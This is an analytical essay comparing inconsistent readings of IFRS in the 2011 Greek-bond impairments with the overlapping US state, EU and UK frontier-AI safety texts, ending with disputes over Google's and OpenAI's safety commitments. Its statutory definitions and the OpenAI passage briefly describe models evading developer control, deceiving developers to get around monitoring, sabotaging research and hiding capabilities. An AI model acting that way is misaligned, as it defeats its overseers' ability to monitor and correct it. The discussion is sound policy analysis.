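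On 4 August, Hans Hoogervorst, who chaired the IASB, wrote to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). According to The Accountant, he complained that companies were using the proposed restructuring to estimate losses on available-for-sale bonds "rather than using the amount reflected by current market prices". He also criticised the use of internal valuation models instead of market prices. He named no company or country. The IASB does not normally comment on how companies apply its Standards, but Hoogervorst thought the inconsistency was visible enough to justify an exception.

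The IASB's letter referring the problem to ESMA had no legal force. ESMA, which could not punish anyone itself, said it was investigating and pointed out that enforcement belonged to national authorities. A week earlier, ESMA (2011) had described the IFRS Interpretations Committee as the source of authoritative guidance on what IFRS means.

Germany's institute of auditors met on 19 July, two days before the rescue plan, and concluded that companies needed to recognise an impairment on Greek sovereign debt at 30 June (IAS Plus, *German Institute of Auditors expresses view on impairment of Greek sovereign debt*, 2011). Most large banks came to agree that a loss existed, but the institute's conclusion did not by itself settle how large the loss should be.

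### ESMA's review of 53 institutions

ESMA and the national authorities then examined the half-year accounts of 53 financial institutions. ESMA published the findings on 25 November in *Sovereign Debt in IFRS Financial Statements* (2011).

Of the 34 institutions with bonds available for sale, 20 used market prices at level 1, three used level 2 and four used level 3. ESMA could not identify the method used by another four. The last three recorded the fall in value outside profit and recognised no impairment. The headlines about 21 per cent tended to obscure the fact that a clear majority had used market prices.

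Institutions could use different methods with little effect on their accounts. Of the 23 institutions holding bonds to maturity, ten took 21 per cent off the face value. Some discounted expected payments at the original interest rate, as IAS 39 required, and arrived at losses of between 17 and 23 per cent. Others used the plan's 9 per cent rate. ESMA rejected the 9 per cent rate but was prepared to accept the flat 21 per cent as a shortcut in some circumstances, provided that the proper calculation would have given materially the same result.

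Companies also disagreed about whether to book a loss on bonds maturing after July 2020, which the rescue plan did not cover. ESMA said that the risk of default belongs to the borrower, not to one particular bond, so Greece's difficulties put payments on these bonds at risk too. The size of the loss remained a matter of judgement. Two institutions that had decided not to join the plan booked no impairment at all, which was also inconsistent with ESMA's reasoning.

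The main dispute was whether Greek bonds had an active market. ESMA looked at trading data from the Bank of Greece and found that some did, so holders should have used quoted prices for those. For the others, holders could use level 2 models because similar bonds and credit derivatives provided observable data, and ESMA saw no need for level 3. BNP Paribas therefore had a point about thin trading, but that did not entitle a company to replace market evidence with the 21 per cent in the plan.

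ESMA's opinion was not binding. ESMA described it as something for national authorities to consider in their enforcement decisions, and left it to them to order corrections of material errors.

### Why the figures converged

By the end of 2011, companies' losses had become much more alike. ESMA reviewed the annual accounts of 42 institutions with about €80 billion of gross exposure to Greek government bonds and found good consistency in the level of impairment (Mondo Visione, *ESMA Publishes Review Of Accounting Treatment Of Greek Sovereign Debt*, 2012). Disclosure was still poor, particularly about maturities and how companies had valued their bonds.

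On 26 October European leaders proposed that private holders accept a cut of 50 per cent in the bonds' face value. After that, it was very difficult for anyone to defend a loss of 21 per cent, whatever they thought IAS 39 meant. ESMA's opinion, which appeared about five weeks before the year-end, probably helped too, but even without it banks would have had good reason to book a much larger loss.

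In its announcement, ESMA did not identify any company that had to correct its June accounts. ESMA said it expected national regulators to take action against infringements, or to have done so already.

In early 2012 Greece asked private investors to exchange their old bonds for new bonds and other assets. Holders had to decide whether to account for this as the old asset on changed terms or as a new one. In April, ESMA asked the IFRS Interpretations Committee about the restructuring (IAS Plus, *ESMA comment letter regarding the IFRS Interpretations Committee's agenda decision on GGBs*, 2012). The Committee tentatively answered that companies should remove the old bonds from their accounts entirely, and ESMA (2012) had written to agree by 26 July.

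That took about three months, which is quick for a body that consults in public but would have been too slow in July 2011, when companies were about to publish their half-year accounts. The Committee's question in 2012 was also easier, because every participant in the exchange faced broadly the same terms. In 2011 the answer depended on which bonds a company held, how it had classified them and how often they traded.

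### Permitted choice or inconsistent reading?

A defender of IFRS could argue that much of the variety in the Greek case was legitimate. The Standard allowed two ways to measure the same bond and required managers to estimate payments that nobody could know. The table sorts the differences by the rules as ESMA and Gebhardt understood them.

| What companies did | What IAS 39 allowed | Source of the difference |
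|---|---|---|
| Booked different losses on the same bond in different categories | A separate measurement rule for each category | Permitted choice |
| Expected different payments on bonds held to maturity | An estimate by management | Judgement about the future |
| Discounted those payments at 9 per cent | The bond's original interest rate | Inconsistent reading, or an error |
| Disagreed about whether a particular bond had an active market | An assessment of how that bond traded | Judgement about facts |
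| Took 21 per cent off bonds available for sale because the plan said so | Fair value based on market evidence | Inconsistent reading, or an error |
| Booked nothing on bonds maturing after July 2020 | An estimate of the loss, once there was evidence of default risk | Inconsistent reading about whether a loss existed |

The defence holds for the first, second and fourth rows, but it doesn't explain the others. Gebhardt makes a similar division. He isn't surprised that companies estimated future payments differently, but he thinks some gave "less valid reasons" for how they treated available-for-sale bonds.

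It is harder to tell whether the companies in those other rows misunderstood the rule or understood it and preferred to report a smaller loss. Hoogervorst wrote that some were "not following IAS 39", which sounds more like a breach than a disagreement. But experts disagreed on some points. ESMA was confident that there was objective evidence of impairment at 30 June. Gebhardt checked the Standard's list of loss events and found only that it did not "clearly reject" that conclusion. He supported the conclusion by treating the July plan as evidence of conditions that already existed in June. Banco BPI of Portugal expected the restructuring to succeed and booked no loss.

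An explanation may be enough to correct a company that misreads a rule in good faith, but one that has picked the reading that protects its profits needs an auditor or regulator who will reject the result. The published accounts rarely show which happened, because either kind of company will describe what it did as an interpretation.

### National habits

The Greek case involved one asset during a crisis, but Kvaal and Nobes (2010), in *International Differences in IFRS Policy Choice*, looked for national patterns in ordinary accounts. They recorded how each of the largest listed companies in Australia, France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom had handled sixteen topics where IFRS offered a choice. These included whether to value inventories on a first-in, first-out basis or at average cost, and how to include a share of a joint venture.

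Companies tended to keep their old national practices wherever IFRS allowed it, so a company's country still helped to predict its choices. Kvaal and Nobes (2012) returned to the subject in *IFRS Policy Changes and the Continuation of National Patterns of IFRS Practice* and found that these patterns had largely survived the first years under IFRS.

Both papers are good evidence that national habits persist, but people sometimes cite them for more than they show. They studied options that the text explicitly allows, so a German company and a British company could make opposite choices while agreeing completely about what the Standard meant. In that case an interpreter has nothing to correct, and the IASB would have to remove the option to make the companies' accounting more alike.

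In 2011, while the United States was considering whether to bring IFRS into its own system, the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published *An Analysis of IFRS in Practice*, a review of the accounts of 183 large companies from 22 countries. The accounts generally appeared to comply with IFRS, but companies applied the Standards differently, which made their accounts harder to compare. The staff traced these differences to several causes, including options the Standards explicitly allow, gaps in the guidance and possible non-compliance. Many companies disclosed too little for the staff to tell which cause applied.

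The staff found that guidance from local regulators and standard-setters often narrowed the range of treatments that companies in a country used. This made those companies easier to compare with each other, but could make them harder to compare with companies abroad. A regulator can therefore contribute to international differences without contradicting IFRS, by telling companies which of two permitted treatments it prefers.

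The same caution applies to AI safety frameworks, because California's SB 53 leaves much of a framework's content to the developer. Two companies with very different testing schedules may both be reading the statute correctly. Counting the differences between frameworks, as Kvaal and Nobes counted accounting choices, would show how much freedom developers have used, but not whether officials in different jurisdictions disagree about what a commitment means.

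### Did the benefits come from the rules or from enforcement?

Many early studies found that shares became easier to trade around the time countries made IFRS compulsory. Several European countries also strengthened the enforcement of company reporting at about the same time, so the common rules may not have been the only cause. Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013) tried to separate the two effects in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*.

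They measured market liquidity, roughly how easily and cheaply investors can buy and sell a share, and compared countries that adopted IFRS and substantially changed enforcement with countries that only adopted IFRS. Liquidity improved mainly in five European countries that had made both changes. Countries that adopted IFRS without strengthening enforcement saw little benefit, even where their legal systems were already strong. They also found similar improvements among companies that came under stronger enforcement but did not switch to IFRS at that time.

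This last comparison shows a benefit from enforcement without a change of rules. The study undermines the assumption that countries get most of the benefit by adopting the same text, but it doesn't show that common rules are worthless. Liquidity reflects many things that investors care about, and consistent interpretation is at most one of them. Better enforcement might also make interpretation more consistent, if regulators start to question treatments they used to let pass.

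### How much one interpreter achieves

The Committee's recent work gives some reason for optimism about how consistently IFRS is read. The IFRS Foundation's 2024 slides list seven agenda decisions from roughly a year. The Committee explained the accounting in three, closed two because the matter was not widespread, and closed the other two because it had found little diversity in practice. People usually submit a question because they suspect that companies are answering it differently, and that suspicion was sometimes wrong. But seven questions are a small, self-selected sample, and they leave out any differences that nobody has noticed.

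None of this evidence shows how consistent the readings would have been without the Committee, so its effect on consistency is uncertain. The Committee seems to do best with a narrow question about facts that many companies share, as with the Greek bond exchange in 2012. It achieves much less when a powerful jurisdiction objects to the answer, when the text permits several treatments, or when companies need a ruling within weeks.

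There is also little direct evidence of how the national authorities read IFRS. The Greek case documents what companies reported and what some auditors accepted, but it includes no opposite rulings by French and German regulators on the same bond. The French authorities may have agreed with BNP Paribas, which would be a difference in reading. Or they may have disagreed but decided that a correction was not worth pursuing after the year-end accounts had replaced the old figures, which would be a difference in enforcement.

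## Where do the AI texts match, and where do they differ?

The definitions California enacted in September 2025 are the nearest thing AI has to the IFRS Accounting Standards. New York adopted them almost word for word in March 2026 and Illinois did the same in July, so from January 2027 three states will enforce much the same text. No single body is responsible for explaining it to all three. The EU covers similar ground in its own words, and Britain has only the Seoul commitments.

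### One definition in three states

The most important shared term is "catastrophic risk", because it sets the scope of the safety framework that each state requires. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

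- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information people could already find elsewhere, from lawful activity by the federal government, and from harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

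New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) has the same definition as California's, including the exclusions. Almost the only change in the text from the New York State Senate (2026) is "fifty" in place of "50". The definition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, also matches California's except in how it writes numbers.

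The three laws also agree on what a frontier model is: a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. They share a definition of "critical safety incident", which covers four events:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
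- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Illinois even copied what looks like a drafting mistake. New York's law sets a daily penalty for anyone who operates a "large frontier model" in the state without registering. It defines "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", but not "large frontier model". The Illinois act uses the same undefined phrase in the same place, which is hard to explain except by copying. WAND's *AI regulation*, a local television report on the Illinois bill, includes the remark that its provisions "closely mirror what is already law in New York".

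All three laws use the phrase "a single incident" without defining it, so officials could apply the same definition differently. Suppose tests show that a model, acting without supervision, could steal $60 million from each of twenty banks over a weekend. An official who treats the thefts as one incident would count $1.2 billion in losses and find a catastrophic risk, while one who treats them as twenty incidents would find that each falls far below the threshold.

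### Small differences between the copies

Access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model doesn't count as deployment under SB 53 or New York's copy of it. Illinois added "researching" to that exception. A developer that lets a university study an unreleased model is clearly not deploying it under the Illinois text, but under California's the developer would have to argue that the study was a kind of evaluation.

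Illinois also defines a frontier developer differently. In California and New York, a company qualifies if it has begun training a model and "intends to use" more than 10²⁶ operations. The Illinois definition doesn't mention intention, so a company halfway through a very large training run might be a frontier developer in the other two states but could argue that it isn't one yet in Illinois.

California defines "critical safety incident" in two different ways in the same statute. In the main part, theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, but in the part that protects whistleblowers, theft that leads to property damage also counts.

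Specialists already disagree about whether New York requires a more detailed safety framework than California does. California and Illinois require a framework that "describes how" the developer approaches ten topics, including capability thresholds, security and the internal use of models. New York requires one that "describes in detail how" the developer handles the same ten. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the New York and California frameworks "identical". METR thinks New York's have to be more detailed, and the statute's wording supports that reading. It is unclear how much more detail New York will expect, but a developer that publishes one framework for all three states will probably write it to satisfy New York.

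### Three enforcers and no interpreter

Like California, New York and Illinois leave lawsuits to the attorney general and disputed meanings to the state's own judges. None of the laws provides for sending a disputed phrase to a common body or requires officials to consider how another state has read it. A New York judge may well find a California ruling persuasive but doesn't have to follow it.

American courts sometimes presume that a legislature that copies another state's law also adopts the meaning that state's courts had already given it. That presumption will be of little use here, because SB 53 had been in force for less than three months when New York's governor signed the copy, which left California courts almost no time to interpret the original.

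The Californian legislature also instructed courts to construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes. The New York and Illinois acts contain no such instruction, so judges there will apply their states' general rules for reading statutes. Courts in different states could therefore decide a borderline case differently even though the disputed words are the same.

Of the three states' laws, only New York's includes a general power to make rules. An office within the state's Department of Financial Services may adopt regulations to implement the act "as needed" and may consider further reporting or publication requirements. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports there, can make rules only to designate federal requirements as a substitute for the state's own reporting rules. The Illinois act has no general grant either, although the state's emergency management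 agency decides what a developer must include in its registration.

The New York office, known as DIGIT, is already filling in details. Every three months, or on another schedule the office accepts, developers must submit summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the department's guidance now sets quarterly deadlines. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that in September 2026 the governor announced the office's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help review the frameworks that companies submit, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. With this support, New York could well be the first state to form detailed views on what the shared text requires.

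If the office issued a regulation explaining when a risk is "material", it would bind developers only in New York. New York would then have an explanation in its legal text that California and Illinois lacked, whereas before the states might have differed only in how they read the term. Developers might follow the regulation everywhere for convenience, much as companies follow agenda decisions, but the other two attorneys general could still interpret the term differently.

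Even in New York, the office would not have the final say, because it writes the rules but the attorney general decides which larger cases to bring. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) credits the department with broad enforcement authority, but the act lets the office itself fine companies only for registration violations, such as filing late, giving false information or not paying their share of the costs. The attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November 2026.

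Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws amount to a single standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "a de facto national compliance standard", and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them "essentially a national framework". But *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". The single-standard view fits the definitions and the contents of a framework, while the patchwork view fits the duties that a compliance department has to schedule, which vary much more.

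### The five texts side by side

The table's details for the three states come from their statutes. Most of the EU details come from METR's comparison, and the fine comes from Article 101 of the AI Act.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | UK: Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Voluntary since May 2024 |
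| Computing threshold | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵, with exceptions both ways | None |
| Annual revenue for full duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No test | No test |
| Risks | Weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes; loss of control | Same | Same | Weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Severe risks, with thresholds that each company sets |
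| Framework | Public | Public, "in detail" | Public | Goes to the AI Office; public summary if needed | Public |
| Outside checks | Company discloses any it used | Same | Annual independent audit | External evaluators, with exceptions | Company explains how outsiders take part |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
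| Main enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | European AI Office | None |

### Which companies and which risks

The EU's computing threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the EU has no revenue test. A company with annual revenue of $200 million that trains a model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations has the AI Act's full safety duties if it offers the model in Europe, but no such duties in the three states. If it trains its next model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, it becomes a frontier developer in the states and has to report incidents and publish basic facts about the model. It still needs no framework there because its revenue is too low.

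METR notes that the AI Office can also exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it. Coverage in Europe therefore depends partly on the office's judgment, while in the states it depends almost entirely on numerical thresholds.

It is hard to tell how many models fall between the two thresholds. CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 counted three models above 10²⁶ operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. On that basis, CSIS thought SB 53 would reach only OpenAI and xAI. It probably reaches more developers than that. Developers rarely publish how much computing they use, so Epoch's list probably misses some large models, and Anthropic already has a compliance framework for SB 53.

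The EU's Code of Practice also covers more kinds of harm, including harmful manipulation, which has no counterpart in the state definitions. A developer that found its model unusually good at swaying voters would have to assess that risk under the Code, but under the state laws it would have to do so only if it could foresee mass casualties or enormous property losses by one of the three listed routes.

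The EU and US state texts both cover loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons, but the wording differs. The states count a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight, whereas METR's summary of the EU Code refers to "cyber offense" without that condition. A model that makes a human hacker much more effective is therefore more clearly covered by the EU's text than by California's.

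### What developers publish and who checks it

The state laws let the public read a company's whole framework, except for redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The Code requires only a public summary, and only as far as one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office receives the full document, so it will often know more about what a company has promised than the public or officials in Sacramento do. Two authorities could then reach different conclusions about the same company because one has read a fuller document than the other.

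The timing of reports on individual models differs too. In the states, a developer publishes a transparency report before or when it deploys a model. Under the Code, the developer must submit a fuller report, including why it considers the risks acceptable, to the AI Office before the model goes on the European market.

Illinois's SB 315 leaves a gap in 2027. It requires large developers to summarise the risk assessments they carried out under their frameworks in their transparency reports. The act sets no later start date for these reports, but it doesn't require a framework until January 2028. Companies will presumably describe the frameworks they already have for California, but the act doesn't make clear whether they must.

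Only Illinois requires an audit. According to CSIS, California legislators added a requirement for third-party checks to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition. Both states now ask companies only to describe how they use third parties and to disclose how far third parties took part in assessing a model.

An external evaluator under the EU Code tests the model itself, unlike the Illinois auditor. METR notes a recommendation to give evaluators at least twenty business days with the model before release. A developer can skip the external evaluator if its new model is at least as safe as an existing one, or if it can't find a suitable evaluator.

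The Illinois legislature also required audits to be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards". In accounting, that phrase refers to a large body of professional rules. AI safety auditing is much younger, so the first firms to do it will have unusual freedom to decide what a proper audit involves.

### When does the clock start?

Some secondary accounts contain errors. CSIS gives 15 days as the usual deadline in Illinois, perhaps from an earlier draft, but the enrolled act sets 72 hours. Capitol News Illinois reported the property threshold for catastrophic risk as $1 million instead of $1 billion. In all three states, the deadline shortens to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

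The states also count their deadlines from different moments. Suppose a developer's engineers learn enough on 1 June to have a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. They investigate, and on 10 June the company formally determines that it has.

- In Illinois, the 72 hours run from the facts that support a reasonable belief, so the report is due on 4 June.
- In New York, the report is due within 72 hours of a determination "or" of learning such facts. The natural reading is whichever comes first, which again gives 4 June. A company could argue that meeting either deadline is enough, and report on 13 June.
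- In California, the 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. If the engineers discovered it on 1 June, the deadline is 16 June. If a company discovers an incident only when it is sure, the deadline is 25 June.

A cautious developer would report everywhere on 4 June and avoid the argument. But a company that wanted to delay reporting would have a plausible reading that allowed it in two of the three states.

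The EU's deadline for reporting an incident depends on the type of harm. According to METR, signatories of the Code have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the matter, and a final report within 60 days after that. The state laws let a developer amend its first report but don't require any follow-up.

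### What a breach could cost

A company that broke its framework five times could owe California up to $5 million. New York and Illinois could each claim up to $13 million, because their limit rises to $3 million after the first violation. The three states' total of $31 million is much smaller than the EU's limit, which would be €600 million for a company with worldwide turnover of €20 billion.

These sums depend on what counts as one violation, which none of the state laws defines. If a developer promises to test every model but skips the tests on one model for a month, that could count as one violation or as thirty, one for each day.

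The main penalty clauses in all three states apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones also have to report critical safety incidents, but the attorney general could not use these clauses to fine one that failed to report. California's legislators may have meant to spare smaller companies, and the other two states kept the same limit.

All three laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with a framework. They exempt statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This protects a developer that says it followed its framework because it honestly and reasonably read an ambiguous promise in its own favour. But the exemption covers only the statement, so if a judge reads the promise more strictly, the attorney general can still seek a penalty for breaking it.

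### Britain and South Korea

Britain has no statute on frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' agreement, but it isn't a regulator and can't fine a company or stop a release.

Companies that signed the voluntary Seoul commitments promised to abandon a model if its risks stay above the thresholds, but SB 53 and its two copies contain no equivalent. The state laws require a company to describe how it reviews its safeguards before deciding to deploy, but leave the decision to the company. California can enforce a promise to stop only if the company includes it in its framework, and a company worried about enforcement can leave it out.

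South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed after the Seoul summit, took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of the largest systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and to be ready to respond to safety incidents. The implementing decree uses the same computing threshold as the American states, 10²⁶ operations, but the maximum fine is only 30 million won (roughly $20,000).

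### Why are the texts so alike?

CSIS attributes the similarity to the same small group of companies, academics and campaigners having helped draft most of these texts between 2023 and 2025. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047, the stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and then chaired the group working on technical risk mitigation for the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of another group working on the Code and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that California's governor commissioned after the veto. State legislators also coordinated with each other, and some of the campaign groups had the same funders.

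The alternative is that the EU exported its approach. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread abroad, either because other governments copy them or because companies find it easier to follow one strict set of rules everywhere. The dates allow for this, since the AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models began in August 2025 and California's governor signed SB 53 the next month.

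But the states did not adopt the details that make the EU's approach distinctive. They kept a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which CSIS traces to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. They also left out manipulation and required companies to publish their frameworks in full. In their findings, the legislatures of California and New York both named a different source, describing safety frameworks as a best practice that the major developers had already established voluntarily.

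The EU may have had some influence through the companies, which already needed frameworks for Europe and so had less reason to fight a similar duty at home. State legislators also seem to have seen EU rules as a possible substitute for their own. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced that February, would have let developers meet its publication requirements by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements. SB 315 contains no such provision.

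New York's definitions match California's because the governor insisted on it, so neither explanation is needed there. When Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine reports. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, she had reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's law or veto it. Her compromise with the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, brought in much of the Californian text, including whole sentences, and kept several of New York's own provisions. CSIS's account still explains why the American and European laws have similar parts.

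### Will the copies stay alike?

When the IASB amends a Standard, the change goes to every country that uses the Standard, even if some delay the change or delete parts of it. The three states have no such arrangement. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. If California's legislature raised the computing threshold to 10²⁷, New York and Illinois would keep the old figure until their own legislatures changed it. The New York office can recommend changes to its state's law from 2028, and the Illinois agency from 2029.

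New York legislators have proposed a bill that would make their state's AI rules less like California's. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes "RAISE Act 2.0", which would fine developers up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. It would require annual outside audits, as Illinois does, and quarterly reports on research done by AI systems. It would also cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, whatever its revenue. A company with large investors but few customers could then have the full duties in New York and only the basic ones in California.

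## Have the same words already been read in different ways?

Developers and their critics have publicly disagreed about what a safety commitment means in at least two cases. In 2025, British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google replied that it was keeping them. In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework and, by doing so, California's SB 53. OpenAI said the group had misread the framework. Both disputes were between a company and its critics, not yet between two authorities, and neither the British government nor California's attorney general would say who was right.

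### Google's "experimental" release

TIME, which saw the parliamentarians' letter before publication, and PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a background paper from the campaign group that organised it, give much the same chronology for 2025:

- **25 March:** Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model. It publishes no model card, the document in which it usually reports safety tests.
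- **3 April:** Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, tells the news site TechCrunch that there is no card because the release is experimental. She adds that Google has already run safety tests.
- **16 April:** Google publishes a card with a brief section on safety.
- **28 April:** A 17-page version follows. It mentions "third-party external testers" but does not name them.
- **29 August:** PauseAI publishes the letter.

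PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, lists 63 names from Westminster and the devolved legislatures, though the press reported 60. The signatories relied mainly on paragraph VIII of the Seoul text, under which companies explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing their models' risks. They also cited the promises to assess risks "before deploying" a model and to provide "public transparency".

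Google told TIME that it was fulfilling the Seoul commitments. It said it had shared the model with Britain's AI Security Institute and outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but the institute had received it only after the public release.

The text gives limited support to the complaint about lateness. AGORA's copy of the commitments sets a deadline for publishing a safety framework but none for reporting on an individual model. It also leaves open whether a company must explain the role of outsiders for each model or can describe its general practice. PauseAI's background paper similarly accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks before deployment, but of "explicitly" violating paragraph VIII, because Google would not say whether governments had taken part even when reporters asked.

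The allegation about paragraph VIII is the stronger one. The words "if at all" let a company answer that no government was involved, but it is hard to read them as permission not to answer. Google answered by the end of August, which left the question of whether an explanation five months after the release still counts.

The text did not oblige Google to involve the British institute. Under paragraph I, risk assessments "should" consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and the paragraph mentions a company's home government, which for Google is the US government. PauseAI's director told TIME that the group concentrated on Google because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

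Google's use of the word "experimental" could affect when its Seoul commitments apply, though Google may not have intended this. Doshi was explaining when Google publishes model cards, not interpreting the commitments. She said that Google releases an experimental model in a limited way to collect feedback and improve it, then publishes the card at the production launch. But if an experimental release isn't deployment, none of the promises that depend on deployment apply yet. Even the institute's access after 25 March could then count as testing before deployment. The signatories asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, which suggests they knew the text left the word open to interpretation.

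"Limited" was also an odd description of a model that Google had offered to its hundreds of millions of free users days before Doshi spoke, saying it wanted to get it "into more people's hands asap". Google DeepMind's *Model cards* notes that the company released an earlier model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, "as an experimental model only". If a card is due only at the production launch, a model that stays experimental may never need one.

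In the same year, OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that the model was "not a frontier model", according to Nolan (2025) in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*. OpenAI had other models that did better on many benchmarks. The Seoul text gives this argument some support, because it covers only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A literal reading would let a developer exclude every release weaker than the best model available. SB 53's computing threshold makes such exclusions much harder.

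### The same release under three texts

SB 53 and the EU's duties for general-purpose AI did not yet apply in March 2025, so one can only infer how officials today would treat a release like Google's.

Under SB 53, access to a model does not count as deployment if its "primary purpose" is to develop or evaluate the model, so a Californian official would have to decide whether that was the main purpose here. Google wanted feedback, which would support that view, but it also wanted to reach as many people as possible, which would count against it. If the official concluded that Google had deployed the model, the transparency report would have been due on the day of release, and the card would have been 22 days late.

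The European AI Office would probably find the case easier. Under the AI Act, a company that supplies a model in the course of business makes it available on the market, even if the model is free, so the label "experimental" would make little difference. Google would have had to send the office a report before the release.

A British official would have only the Seoul text, and would have to decide what "deployment" means, when an explanation is due and how detailed it has to be. Even an official who accepted the signatories' definition of deployment could find that Google had kept its promise, because the text sets no date for the explanation.

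Most of this variation comes from differences in wording. But California and New York both use the words "primary purpose", and their officials could easily read those words differently when judging a free release to the whole public that also serves as a test.

### OpenAI's disputed safeguard

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model OpenAI had treated as High in cybersecurity, which means roughly that it could remove the bottlenecks that limit large-scale hacking. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable but could not rule it out, so it applied the associated safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less guarded and called it the first model that "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026).

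The dispute concerns one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The safeguards column for High cybersecurity requires protection against misuse for external deployment. It also requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", and it lists no further condition. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for instance by sabotaging research or hiding what it can do.

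The column beside it, which describes the risks, does contain a condition. OpenAI warns there that a model able to get around its controls could stop the company from managing all its other risks, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". OpenAI defines that capability as carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

The Midas Project read the safeguards column literally, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). On that reading, OpenAI needed the misalignment safeguards because the model had reached the High category, and the group said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI read the condition in the risk column as applying to the safeguards too. It therefore held that the model needed them only if it was also capable of long-range autonomy, which OpenAI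 believed it was not.

OpenAI set out this reading in the system card on the day it released the model. It wrote that it had "recently realized" its wording was "ambiguous" and would make its "intended meaning" more explicit in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

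Whether OpenAI complied depends heavily on which reading is right, because the company came close to conceding the other points. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but only asynchronously, so the monitoring could not prevent harm as it happened. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, the document that explains why the company's protections are sufficient.

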